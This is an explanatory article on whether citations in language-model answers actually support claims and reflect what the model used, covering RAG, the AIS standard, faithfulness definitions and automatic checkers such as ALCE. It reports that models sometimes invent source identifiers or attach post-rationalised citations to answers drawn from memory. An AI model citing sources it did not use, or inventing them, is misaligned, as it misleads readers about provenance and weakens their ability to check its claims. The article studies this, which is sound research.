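# Citations in language-model answers: whether the cited sources support the claims

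## What a citation in a language model's answer is meant to provide

A citation in a language model's answer is a marker, usually a number or a link, that ties part of the answer to a document. Chatbots that search the web add these markers, and so do assistants that companies use to answer questions from their own contracts and handbooks. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) counted 28 papers on the subject from 2023 and 96 from 2024.

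A scholar who adds a footnote has normally read the source, taken the statement from it, and judged the source good enough to rely on. Readers may assume the same of a citation marker in a language model's answer because it looks like a footnote. But the marker doesn't guarantee that any of these steps took place, because of how the model generates the answer.

### From question to cited answer

The commonest method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: software fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a search component, the retriever, to a text-writing model, the generator. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turned each chunk z into a vector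 d(z), which is a list of numbers, and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The better the two vectors line up, the likelier the retriever is to pick the chunk:

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

In the simpler of their two versions, the generator calculates how likely an answer is given each of the top chunks separately, and the system averages the results, weighting each chunk by its retrieval probability. This averaging doesn't produce a citation. Schreieder and colleagues note that developers have to add something to standard RAG before it refers to its sources.

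Often the only thing added to a model to make it cite sources is a prompt. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tests a basic setup in which the prompt opens with an instruction to write an accurate, concise answer with citations. The retrieved passages follow, each with a number and a title, and then the question. The model writes its answer and puts passage numbers after its sentences.

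In an invented example, someone asks an assistant what share of its drinking water the town of Aldermoor loses to leaks. The retriever returns a newspaper item about a burst main, a short passage from the water company's 200-page annual report, and a page of advice on reporting leaks. Software numbers them 1 to 3 and pastes them into the prompt. The model writes "The loss is about 18 per cent" and adds a marker for passage 2, and the interface turns the marker into a link.

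The model produces that marker as it produces every other word, by predicting what comes next. This procedure does not look up which passage, if any, the figure came from. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model never to invent source identifiers, which suggests that models sometimes do.

### Parametric memory

A model also has knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues called this parametric memory, and the searchable index of documents non-parametric memory. A model can still draw on its parametric memory when passages are placed in the prompt.

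The researchers' own experiments showed that the system could draw on its weights as well as on the documents it retrieved. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it gave the right answer 11.8 per cent of the time when no retrieved document contained it, whereas a system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero. In another test, the model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway while the researchers tracked how much it relied on each document for each word. One document dominated as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its influence faded after the first word. Given only "The Sun" and no documents, the generator still completed the title correctly. Part of a single book title can therefore depend on a retrieved document and the rest on the model's weights.

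Training can encourage a model to rely on what it has memorised. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) points out that ATLAS, another retrieval model, was trained with contexts of varying quality and so had to learn ways to handle poor ones, including using memorised information.

The two routes can produce the same answer and citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked to name the capital of Germany. One passage in the prompt states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model may take the answer from the first passage and cite it. It may also answer from memory, then look for a passage that matches its answer and cite the first one. It may even cite the nightlife passage because it contains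 the word "Berlin".

### The claim behind the words

To check a citation, a reader has to know which claim it is attached to. A claim is a single checkable statement with its pronouns and missing context filled in, and answers rarely include the full claim. For example, "The loss is about 18 per cent" might be short for "In 2024, leaks took about 18 per cent of the drinking water supplied to Aldermoor."

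*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to show what a statement must include before it can be checked. Asked how old Harrison was when the album came out, the system replies "he was 25 years old". Replacing "he" with Harrison's name is not enough, since everyone who reaches 26 was once 25, so the claim must also mention the album's release. Some claims need the date they were made as well. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

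Rashkin and colleagues therefore pair each claim s with a time and compare it with identified parts P of a source. The claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, a claim that correctly states Harrison's age at the album's release passes if P gives his birth as February 1943 and the release as November 1968, even though the listener has to subtract one date from the other. The test does not check whether P is correct.

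When a citation marker is attached to a single word, it is harder to tell which claim the source is meant to support. Wallat and colleagues show an answer that attaches a citation only to the word "tallest", when the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. In another of their examples, the user asks how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites three documents for the title, which the user had supplied, and none for "three months", so counting the markers would make it seem well sourced.

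Evaluations often simplify what counts as one statement. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, but a sentence can contain several claims, and the cited passage may support only some of them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead lets a statement begin and end at any word of the answer.

### The evidence anchor: source, excerpt and location

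An evidence anchor ties a cited claim to its evidence. A complete anchor includes the source, the excerpt relied on, and the excerpt's location in that source. Deployed systems vary in how much of this information they supply.

Many citations give only the source. xAI's citations are numbered links to web addresses. OpenAI's web-search tool returns the address, the title and the part of the *answer* where the model used the source, but no excerpt from the source. A reader can use this to judge who published the document and whether to believe them. The Aldermoor figure comes from the water company, which is well informed about its leaks but has an interest in how they look. However, the link opens a 200-page report, and a reader who searches it without finding the figure cannot tell whether it is missing or just hard to find. It may well be missing. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026)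 observe in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* that a cited document can cover the right subject and still contain no supporting evidence.

Research systems also tend to cite whole documents or paragraphs. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, citations point to whole documents in 43 per cent of the studies, paragraphs in 40 per cent, sentences in 12 per cent and smaller units in 2 per cent. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily than the whole web pages that Microsoft's Bing Chat cited.

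A reader can compare an excerpt with a claim in seconds, but an accurate excerpt can still seem to support a false claim if its context is missing. For example, a water company's report might say, "In the northern zone, where we replaced the mains, results were better. Leakage fell to 18 per cent of water supplied." An excerpt containing only the second sentence would seem to support the claim that leakage in the whole town fell to 18 per cent, even if the town as a whole loses 27 per cent. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the software that split the report into chunks cut between those two sentences, the model never received the first one.

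The location exposes the problem, because a reader given "page 112, second paragraph" can open the report there and see the line above. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes an anchor with all three parts: the document, the exact cited text, and a character range for plain text or a page range for a PDF. OpenAI's formatting guide calls citations of whole documents "not very precise" and line ranges "more difficult for the model", and recommends citing blocks of text, such as a contract paragraph, for most systems. Yeginbergen and colleagues likewise found that models identify the right document more reliably than the right passage within it.

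A cited location is also reliable only for one version of a document. Suppose the company corrects its northern figure to 21 per cent and posts the new report at the old address. A reader who has only the link won't find the 18 per cent figure and may conclude that the model made it up. With a saved excerpt and a date, the reader could tell that the page had changed. Researchers avoid this problem by using fixed copies of their sources, as Gao and colleagues did with a Wikipedia snapshot from 20 December 2018, but pages found through live search can change after they are cited. The sample employee handbook in OpenAI's guide has an "Updated" date, but the guide lists timestamps as optional.

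### Early history

Cited answers of this kind go back to the early 2020s. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. The model searched Bing, opened pages and quoted extracts, which the system stored with the page title and domain name. It then wrote its answer from those extracts. In March 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's GopherCite, which drew on Google Search results and gave a claim, a document title and a verbatim quotation. The paper contrasts this with Google's LaMDA, which showed only a web address and left the checking to the user. Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80 per cent of a filtered set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that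 asked for explanations. By 2023, the commercial services Bing Chat and Perplexity also answered with references to web pages (Gao and colleagues, 2023).

### Verification, provenance and trust

WebGPT included references to help people grade its answers. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging an arbitrary claim is very hard, since it may be technical, subjective or vague, while judging whether a few given sources support it is much easier and makes graders agree more often. Citations most directly help with this kind of checking. According to Schreieder and colleagues, in-line markers let a reader check an answer claim by claim, and quotations or highlighting also show which words of the source to look at.

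Some claims are hard to support with a quotation. To back "No US President was ever an AI researcher", an example from Menick and colleagues, a system would have to list every president's occupation. A quotation also cannot show what the model left out. Menick and colleagues mention a convincing-sounding study that several others failed to replicate, and Nakano and colleagues warn that their training procedure rewards a model for picking references that graders find persuasive, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

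Readers may also take a citation as a statement of where the claim came from. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output, from contributive attribution, which finds the training documents that influenced the model to produce it. The same distinction applies to passages in a prompt, because a passage can support a claim that the model would have written without it. The difference matters most when an answer is wrong. If the Aldermoor figure came from passage 2, the operator can replace the passage, but a better passage may not change the answer if the figure came from the model's weights.

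Early designs did not promise provenance. GopherCite writes the claim first and then a quotation to go with it, so that the probability of the whole output factors as

P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

where c stands for the retrieved documents. The documents are available at both steps, so the answer may well depend on them. But Menick and colleagues state that their method makes no attempt to guarantee that the quotation reflects the reason the model gave its answer. OpenAI's search tool can now return a list of every page the model consulted, often longer than the list of pages it cites. That is a fuller record of what the model had access to, though a bare list of addresses does not connect any page to any claim.

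Finally, people use citations to decide how far to trust an answer, even when they don't intend to click. Nakano and colleagues feared that users would rely too much on WebGPT's answers, which looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations. A citation is a crude guide to whether a claim is true, since it looks the same on a solid fact and on a misreading, and a source can support a claim that is plainly false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. The underlying Gopher model, which gave no evidence with its answers, had scored 21.2 per cent on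 the second measure.

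## Support and use: the two things a citation can assert

When an assistant puts a citation marker after "The loss is about 18 per cent", the marker may mean that the cited passage supports the figure, or that the model used the passage to get it. Anyone who has the answer and the passage can check support, and most evaluations of citations test this. Use is a fact about how the model produced the answer, which neither the answer nor the passage records. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) are referring to use when they call the marker "a promise about provenance" in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

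### The standard for support

The usual standard for support is the one that Rashkin and colleagues named "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The "According to P, s" test is its core, and the full definition sets four conditions on a sentence s in its context:

1. The system supplies, along with s, a set of parts P of some collection of documents.
2. A reader can tell what s means in its context.
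3. The explicature of s, which is the sentence rewritten so that it makes sense alone, is a statement and not, say, a question.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", that the explicature holds according to P.

In the conversation about George Harrison's age, the reply "it was 25" fails the second condition, because "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and the reader can't be sure what was 25. "Have you heard that album?" is clear enough but fails the third condition.

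The fourth condition leaves room for judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know these three films make up the trilogy and assume all three times refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and took the majority view. They hid the source until a rater had decided whether the answer was clear, because raters who can see the source tend to fill in what the answer leaves out. An answer that changed a small detail or dropped important context counted as unsupported.

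The standard is strict about support, but it doesn't cover use or whether the source is right. None of the four conditions depends on how the model arrived at the sentence, so s and P could pass even if a librarian chose P a week after the model wrote s.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues make this separation explicit. A source corroborates a piece of output if the output matches its wording, paraphrases it, or logically follows from it. The set of corroborating sources therefore depends only on the output and the documents, not on which model wrote the output.

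Contributive attribution depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues define it by what the model would have written if its training data had lacked the source. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. On one version of their test, a training document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would write only "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would write "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing.

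Their formal definition covers only training documents, and retraining a large model to test each one is impractical. Passages in a prompt are much easier to remove. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the contributive idea to them. In the simplest version, the researcher deletes a passage and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same response R to the query Q:

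log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the passage, Q)

Here C is everything in the prompt that the model can draw on. A large drop means the passage contributed. If the model wrote the claim from parametric memory, no deletion should cause a large drop, and the method should not attribute the claim to any passage.

### What makes a citation faithful

A faithful citation has to pass both kinds of test. In the published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation of document a for claim c faithful if:

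- a is among the documents retrieved for the model,
- a supports c, and
- a had a causal effect on c.

Wallat and colleagues call the second condition correctness. Some earlier papers used "faithfulness" for that condition alone, so its meaning can vary between studies. In their preprint, Wallat and colleagues applied the conditions to the statement that carries the citation marker. In the published version, they apply them to the underlying claim, which matters when a marker follows a single word such as "tallest".

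The paper acknowledges that the causal condition is abstract and offers two more concrete conditions that any faithful citation must meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or draw its statement from another source, such as a second document or its memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents to the prompt should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

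The first condition is hard to check from outside the model. Suppose a tester changes 18 per cent to 31 per cent in the water company's report and the model still writes 18. The model may have ignored the report all along, in which case its original citation was unfaithful. Or it may have relied on the report the first time and fallen back on memory when it met an odd figure, in which case the original citation was faithful. The tester sees the same output either way. Wallat and colleagues judged that current techniques could not settle this, and tested only the second condition, by planting words from an answer in documents that did not support it. A model that cites such a document fails the test. A model that ignores it meets one necessary condition, but may still have answered from memory.

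"Causal effect" is also hard to interpret when the model has already learned what the passage states. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a software manual which correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of the pandas library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the manual from the prompt hardly changes the answer, so the manual gets a score near zero. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is either irrelevant or redundant.

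Philosophers face a similar problem in saying which reason a person's belief is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes some accounts that require the reason to be a contributing cause of the belief, and others that rely on counterfactuals. If someone remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also reads it in an encyclopaedia, the encyclopaedia may contribute to the belief even though the person would believe it anyway. The definition of Wallat and colleagues seems closer to the contributing-cause account, since their first concrete condition allows a model to fall back on memory. Deletion tests measure whether the answer would change without the source, so they are likely to miss some faithful citations, especially of well-known facts.

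Correctness and faithfulness are two of the four criteria that Wallat and colleagues set for citations. The other two are appropriateness (a citation should be relevant and meaningful) and comprehensiveness (the citations should cover all the key points of the answer). The answer about Gabby's coma fails the last two.

Comprehensiveness and faithfulness can conflict. Wallat and colleagues argue that a claim from parametric memory should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Applied strictly, this rule would deprive readers of passages they could use to check the claim. An interface could avoid this by showing the passage and labelling it as a check made after the claim was generated.

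### The four combinations

A cited passage may or may not support the claim, and the model may or may not have used the passage. The Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues covers all four combinations.

| Supports the claim? | Used by the model? | Example | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model reads in a passage that Berlin is the capital, and cites that passage | Faithful |
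| Yes | No | The model remembers the answer, then cites the same passage because it agrees | Post-rationalised; decorative because it played no part in producing the claim |
| No | Yes | The model draws on a passage stating that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites it for Berlin | Decorative because it does not support the claim |
| No | No | The model remembers the answer, then cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin" | Post-rationalised; decorative in both senses |

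Even a careful reader of the source can't tell the first two cases apart. Researchers also use the term "post-rationalised" differently. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, reserve it for the passage that supports the claim but wasn't used, whereas Wallat and colleagues also apply it to the nightlife passage.

Citing a passage that the model used can help readers even when the passage doesn't support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that when a model misreads its context, a search for supporting passages may find nothing, while contributive attribution finds the misread passage. If an assistant reports the northern zone's 18 per cent as the figure for all of Aldermoor, the citation doesn't support the claim, but a reader who checks the cited paragraph can see what went wrong.

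The table assumes that the cited source exists. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes a model that invents a citation while its verdict follows the real authority. It contrasts this with the case it studies, in which a model names a real and accurate authority but its verdict does not depend on it. The table also leaves out whether the claim is true. The system in *ProvenAI* (2026) scores this separately from whether the citations match the expected sources and whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations.

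### Does use matter to a reader?

Someone who wants to know how much water Aldermoor loses may see no reason to care how the model reached its figure. If the company's report gives 18 per cent, it supports that figure whether or not the model read it. Colleagues often recall a figure first and then look up a link to pass on, and nobody objects. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue that, for fact-checking, a single corroborating source is enough to take a statement as true if the sources are up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions.

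Abbas and colleagues object that citations chosen after the answer agree with it "by construction". They argue that a passage that agrees with a claim but was not used to produce it is evidence "lacking confirmatory power". If a system can find a matching passage for almost anything it writes, finding one is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

Bayes' rule shows how much force the objection has. If "found" means that the system found an agreeing passage, then

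P(true | found) = P(found | true) P(true) / [P(found | true) P(true) + P(found | false) P(false)]

Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true, and the system finds an agreeing passage for 90 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. It then cites sources for 63 true claims and 9 false ones, so a cited claim has a 63 in 72 chance of being true, or 87.5 per cent. If the system instead finds an agreeing passage for 80 per cent of the false claims, it cites sources for 24 of them, and the chance falls to 63 in 87, or about 72 per cent. The reader then learns almost nothing from the citation, because 70 per cent of all the claims were true to begin with.

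A missing citation is also weaker evidence that a claim is false in the second case. The first system leaves 7 true claims and 21 false ones uncited, so an uncited claim has a 25 per cent chance of being true, compared with 54 per cent for the second system.

The formula has no term for use. The evidence is weaker because it is so easy to find a passage that agrees with a false claim, for example when the system has many passages to choose from. Suppose, for simplicity, that each passage independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with a true claim and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing with a false one. The system cites a passage if at least one agrees, and the reader learns nothing about the others.

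| Passages searched | Chance of finding agreement, true claim | Chance of finding agreement, false claim | Chance that a cited claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 85% |
| 20 | over 99% | 88% | 73% |

In every row, the passages are equally reliable and the reader sees one agreeing passage. The rows differ only in the size of the search. Real passages are often copied from one another, so the exact figures would differ, but a larger search still gives more chances of finding a passage that agrees with a false claim.

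Philosophers of science call this an observation selection effect. According to *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects*, it occurs when a change in the process of observation changes how well the possible observations distinguish between hypotheses. In an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, a fishing net with wide holes catches only large fish, so the catch is poor evidence that the water holds no small ones. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, notes that most philosophers think people should update on all their evidence, which often includes how they collected it, though they disagree about how to apply this principle. A reader of a cited answer rarely knows how the evidence was collected, because the link leads to the passage the system chose and the reader usually can't see the ones it rejected.

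A passage the model didn't use can still confirm a claim, so the objection from Abbas and colleagues goes too far if it denies this. A claim copied from a passage is also bound to agree with it. If the annual report had given 31 per cent, a model copying it would have written 31, and the citation would have looked just as good. A claim with a faithful citation is therefore only as reliable as that one source. If the model instead produces 18 per cent from its training, and a separate search then finds a report with the same figure, the reader has two pieces of evidence.

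According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, Keynes held that a hypothesis proposed before the theorist saw that it fits the data is typically better supported than one built to fit them, because the theorist usually had some other reason to propose it. A remembered claim can likewise have independent support, which a copied claim lacks.

A second source helps confirm a model's answer only if it is independent. The system should search using the question without the model's answer, and report a passage that disagrees as readily as one that agrees. The passage should also come from a different source than the one the model learned from. If the model learned a wrong date from a Wikipedia page and then cites that page, the two agree only because the model repeated the page's mistake.

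### When support is enough

Support is enough when the reader wants to know whether a claim is true, opens the passage, and has good reason to trust the source on that point. A well-kept collection makes this easier. Suppose a search of the collection finds an agreeing passage for 90 per cent of true claims but only 1 per cent of false ones. Finding such a passage then raises a claim's chance of being true from 70 per cent to 99.5 per cent. Choosing a passage because it agrees with the claim does little harm when the collection has so few false passages, but it can do a lot of harm on the open web, where a search can turn up a page for most positions on a disputed question.

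In that setting, knowing that the model used the passage helps somewhat, because it rules out the possibility that the model settled on its answer first and then looked for a matching passage. But a model can also choose among conflicting passages before it answers, and a faithful citation would not reveal this. A reader who wants to know whether the evidence is one-sided needs to see any passages that disagree with the cited one.

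Use matters more to readers who can't judge the passage or who never open it. Wallat and colleagues have law and medicine in mind, where documents are complex and a simple check for support may miss something. They want a guarantee that the model used the cited documents, so that people can base their trust on the source's credibility. Without that guarantee, a patient who trusts an answer because it cites a clinical guideline may be trusting the model's memory instead. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the belief that cited documents influenced the answer a critical and unverified assumption.

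Use also matters to anyone who will rely on the system after its documents change, because an assistant that was answering from memory may keep giving last year's leakage figure.

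## Checking automatically whether a passage supports a claim

A person can check a citation by reading the passage and deciding whether it supports the claim, but this is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of about 15 judgements an hour, at a cost of 15 dollars. Researchers who want to compare systems on thousands of cited sentences therefore leave most of the checking to software.

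The software splits the answer into claims, fetches the text cited for each one, and runs a checker on each claim and its text. A crude method is to split the answer at full stops. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) breaks medical answers into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, because a long answer that is mostly sound can contain one unsupported statement that matters for safety.

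The checker is usually an entailment model or a model judge. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Gao and colleagues use one called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of labelled text pairs. They enter the cited passage as the premise and the sentence from the answer as the hypothesis, and the model outputs 1 if the sentence follows and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a 1 can also serve as a support score.

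A model judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the possible grades. In principle, it can give reasons and distinguish partial from full support, but its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The best-known scoring rules come from ALCE, a benchmark Gao and colleagues built in 2023. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (requests for explanations from a Reddit forum). Let φ(P, s) be 1 if TRUE classifies text P as entailing sentence s, and 0 otherwise, and let C be the set of passages that s cites.

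**Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if it cites at least one passage and the automatic check finds that its cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise it is 0. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences.

**Citation precision** is a score for each citation. A citation c counts as irrelevant if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone, and
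- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other passages support it anyway.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision of an answer is the average score of its citations.

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example writes three sentences about Aldermoor, using the newspaper item (passage 1), the annual report (passage 2) and the advice page (passage 3).

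| Sentence | Cites | What the checker finds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aldermoor lost about 18 per cent of its drinking water to leaks in 2024." | 1 and 2 | Passage 2 entails it alone; passage 1 does not | 1 | Passage 1: 0. Passage 2: 1 |
| "The company will replace 40 kilometres of mains by 2030." | 2 | The passage gives the length but no date | 0 | 0 |
| "Residents can report a leak by telephone." | 3 | Passage 3 entails it | 1 | 1 |

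Citation recall is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 67 per cent. Citation precision is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 50 per cent. The citation in the middle row scores 0 even though the passage supports most of the sentence, because these rules count a citation as precise only if its sentence is fully supported. A sentence with no citation would lower recall but not affect precision, so a system can raise its precision by citing only when the source is likely to support the whole sentence.

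The rules work well when a claim needs two passages. For example, if one passage gives the amount of water supplied and another gives the amount lost, a claim about the percentage lost needs both. Removing either passage leaves the claim unsupported, so both count as precise. The rules work less well when passages overlap. If passages 4 and 5 together support a sentence and passage 2 repeats part of what they contain, the rules mark passage 2 as irrelevant, although a human rater would say that it partially supports the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but got poor results.

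Copying a source also produces high citation scores. When the researchers submitted the top search result as the answer and cited it to itself, it scored 99.4 per cent on both recall and precision on ASQA. The first two sentences of that result alone scored 98.7 per cent on both, but they contained only 18.9 per cent of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4 per cent for ChatGPT. Citation scores therefore mean little without a separate measure of answer quality.

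ALCE's first results are now mainly of historical interest. With five passages in the prompt, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 per cent on ASQA, 51.1 on ELI5 and 20.5 on QAMPARI, and its precision was within about a point of its recall on all three. GPT-4 had lower recall than ChatGPT on ASQA (68.5) and ELI5 (44.0), but its precision was about the same or better. LLaMA-13B, an open model without instruction training, had a recall of 10.6 on ASQA and 3.1 on ELI5. Researchers were still using the benchmark two years later. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

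### How often checkers agree with people

Gao and colleagues also had people judge a sample of answers. ALCE's verdicts matched the human judgments in 85.1 per cent of cases for recall and 77.6 per cent for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. People agreed with only 66.1 per cent of ALCE's verdicts that a citation was irrelevant.

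The automatic checker and human judges agreed much more closely on averages than on individual sentences. For ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, ALCE put recall at 75.3 per cent and people put it at 74.7, because the checker wrongly passed nearly as many sentences as it wrongly failed. A checker can thus be good enough to compare two systems and still be wrong about one sentence in seven, which is a high error rate for a reader checking a particular sentence.

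The errors no longer cancel out when developers use the checker to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised ALCE's score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6, presumably because the checker had scored some of the chosen answers too high. On ELI5 the gap was smaller, with gains of 10.2 and 8.9 points.

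Li and colleagues tested a wider range of checkers. They pooled seven datasets in which people had labelled whether evidence supports a claim, and balanced them so that the evidence supported the claim in half the cases. They scored the checkers by macro-F1, which averages performance over the two labels, and on which random guessing scores about 50.

Without extra training, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged 73.3 on four of the datasets and 78.9 on the other three. TRUE, a far smaller model, averaged 72.2 and 80.5. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 13,000 examples averaged 77.7 and 81.9. ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, was much harder, and no checker scored above 61.8 on it. GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims in that set. Stricter prompts mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Adding the user's question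 to the prompt didn't help, because the model sometimes rejected evidence that supported the claim when the claim didn't quite answer the question.

A yes-or-no label also hides partial support. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested automatic checkers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from early AI search engines. Human raters had marked 6,616 of the citations as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. The researchers used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each checker's score separated two of these levels at a time.

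| Checker | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (entailment model) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore (similarity of wording and meaning) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge, three grades | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The entailment model was good at distinguishing full support from no support, but clearly worse when partial support was included. The GPT-3.5 judge performed close to chance throughout. Its result, in the last row, is weak evidence about today's judges, but for a few years it was a reason to prefer entailment models.

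Recent judges do better, by varying amounts. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), each of three judges agreed with a human annotator on 90.1 to 95.0 per cent of 101 claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority view of three annotators on five ways of classifying citations, and found kappas from 0.79 to 0.88.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed whether citations fully supported 80 claims, and they agreed with the model judge on only 69 per cent of them. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing, since agreement rose to 75 per cent when one system with hard-to-interpret claims was excluded.

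The weakest agreement between an automatic checker and human annotators comes from law. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that gives each legal claim one of four verdicts. Two law-trained annotators, both collaborators on the project, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.846, but the tool agreed with them at only 0.275. Often the tool and the annotators both found a claim under-supported but gave it different verdicts. The annotators agreed with 15 of the tool's 35 "miscited" labels. A warning that a citation has a problem may therefore be more reliable than the reason given for it.

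Some of this variation comes from the standard rather than the checker, because the definition of support in the previous section leaves the required level of confidence open and judges set it differently. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator in the multimodal search study had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about slight overstatements. The study's two annotators agreed on 87.8 per cent of the 49 claims they both labelled, so near-perfect agreement with any one person would not mean much.

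*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that taking a majority vote among several judges does not solve the problem of arbitrary thresholds, because averaging them produces another arbitrary threshold. The alternative is to measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled and correct for them.

The size of that correction can be large. If s is the true share of citations that support their claims, a is the share of supporting citations that the checker accepts, and b is the share of unsupporting ones that it accepts, then

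share accepted = s × a + (1 − s) × b

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four language models answer 500 medical questions from the BioASQ collection, with citations to abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The entailment model DeBERTa-v3-large then checked each citation against its sentence. When the prompt contained three or five abstracts, it classified only 27 to 41 per cent of the citations as supporting their sentences.

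The middle of that range is 34 per cent. If the checker accepts 80 per cent of supporting citations and 10 per cent of the others, the true share of supporting citations is also about 34 per cent. If it accepts only 60 and 5 per cent, the true share is about 53 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that the reported figure could be far from the true one if the checker often misjudges medical prose.

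Comparisons with a single checker are safer. Ma and colleagues found that support fell further as they added more abstracts, up to 15. When they supplied the documents that experts had marked as relevant, the answers improved but the citations hardly did. Better retrieval therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and much of the problem is probably how the models attach citations.

### Typical errors

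Li and colleagues examined 321 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made as a judge. About 66 per cent occurred because it missed a detail in the claim or the evidence, or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27 per cent occurred because the human annotators had seen the whole web page and the judge had seen only an extract. Most of the errors below come from tests of entailment models or model judges, and newer judges may make some of them less often.

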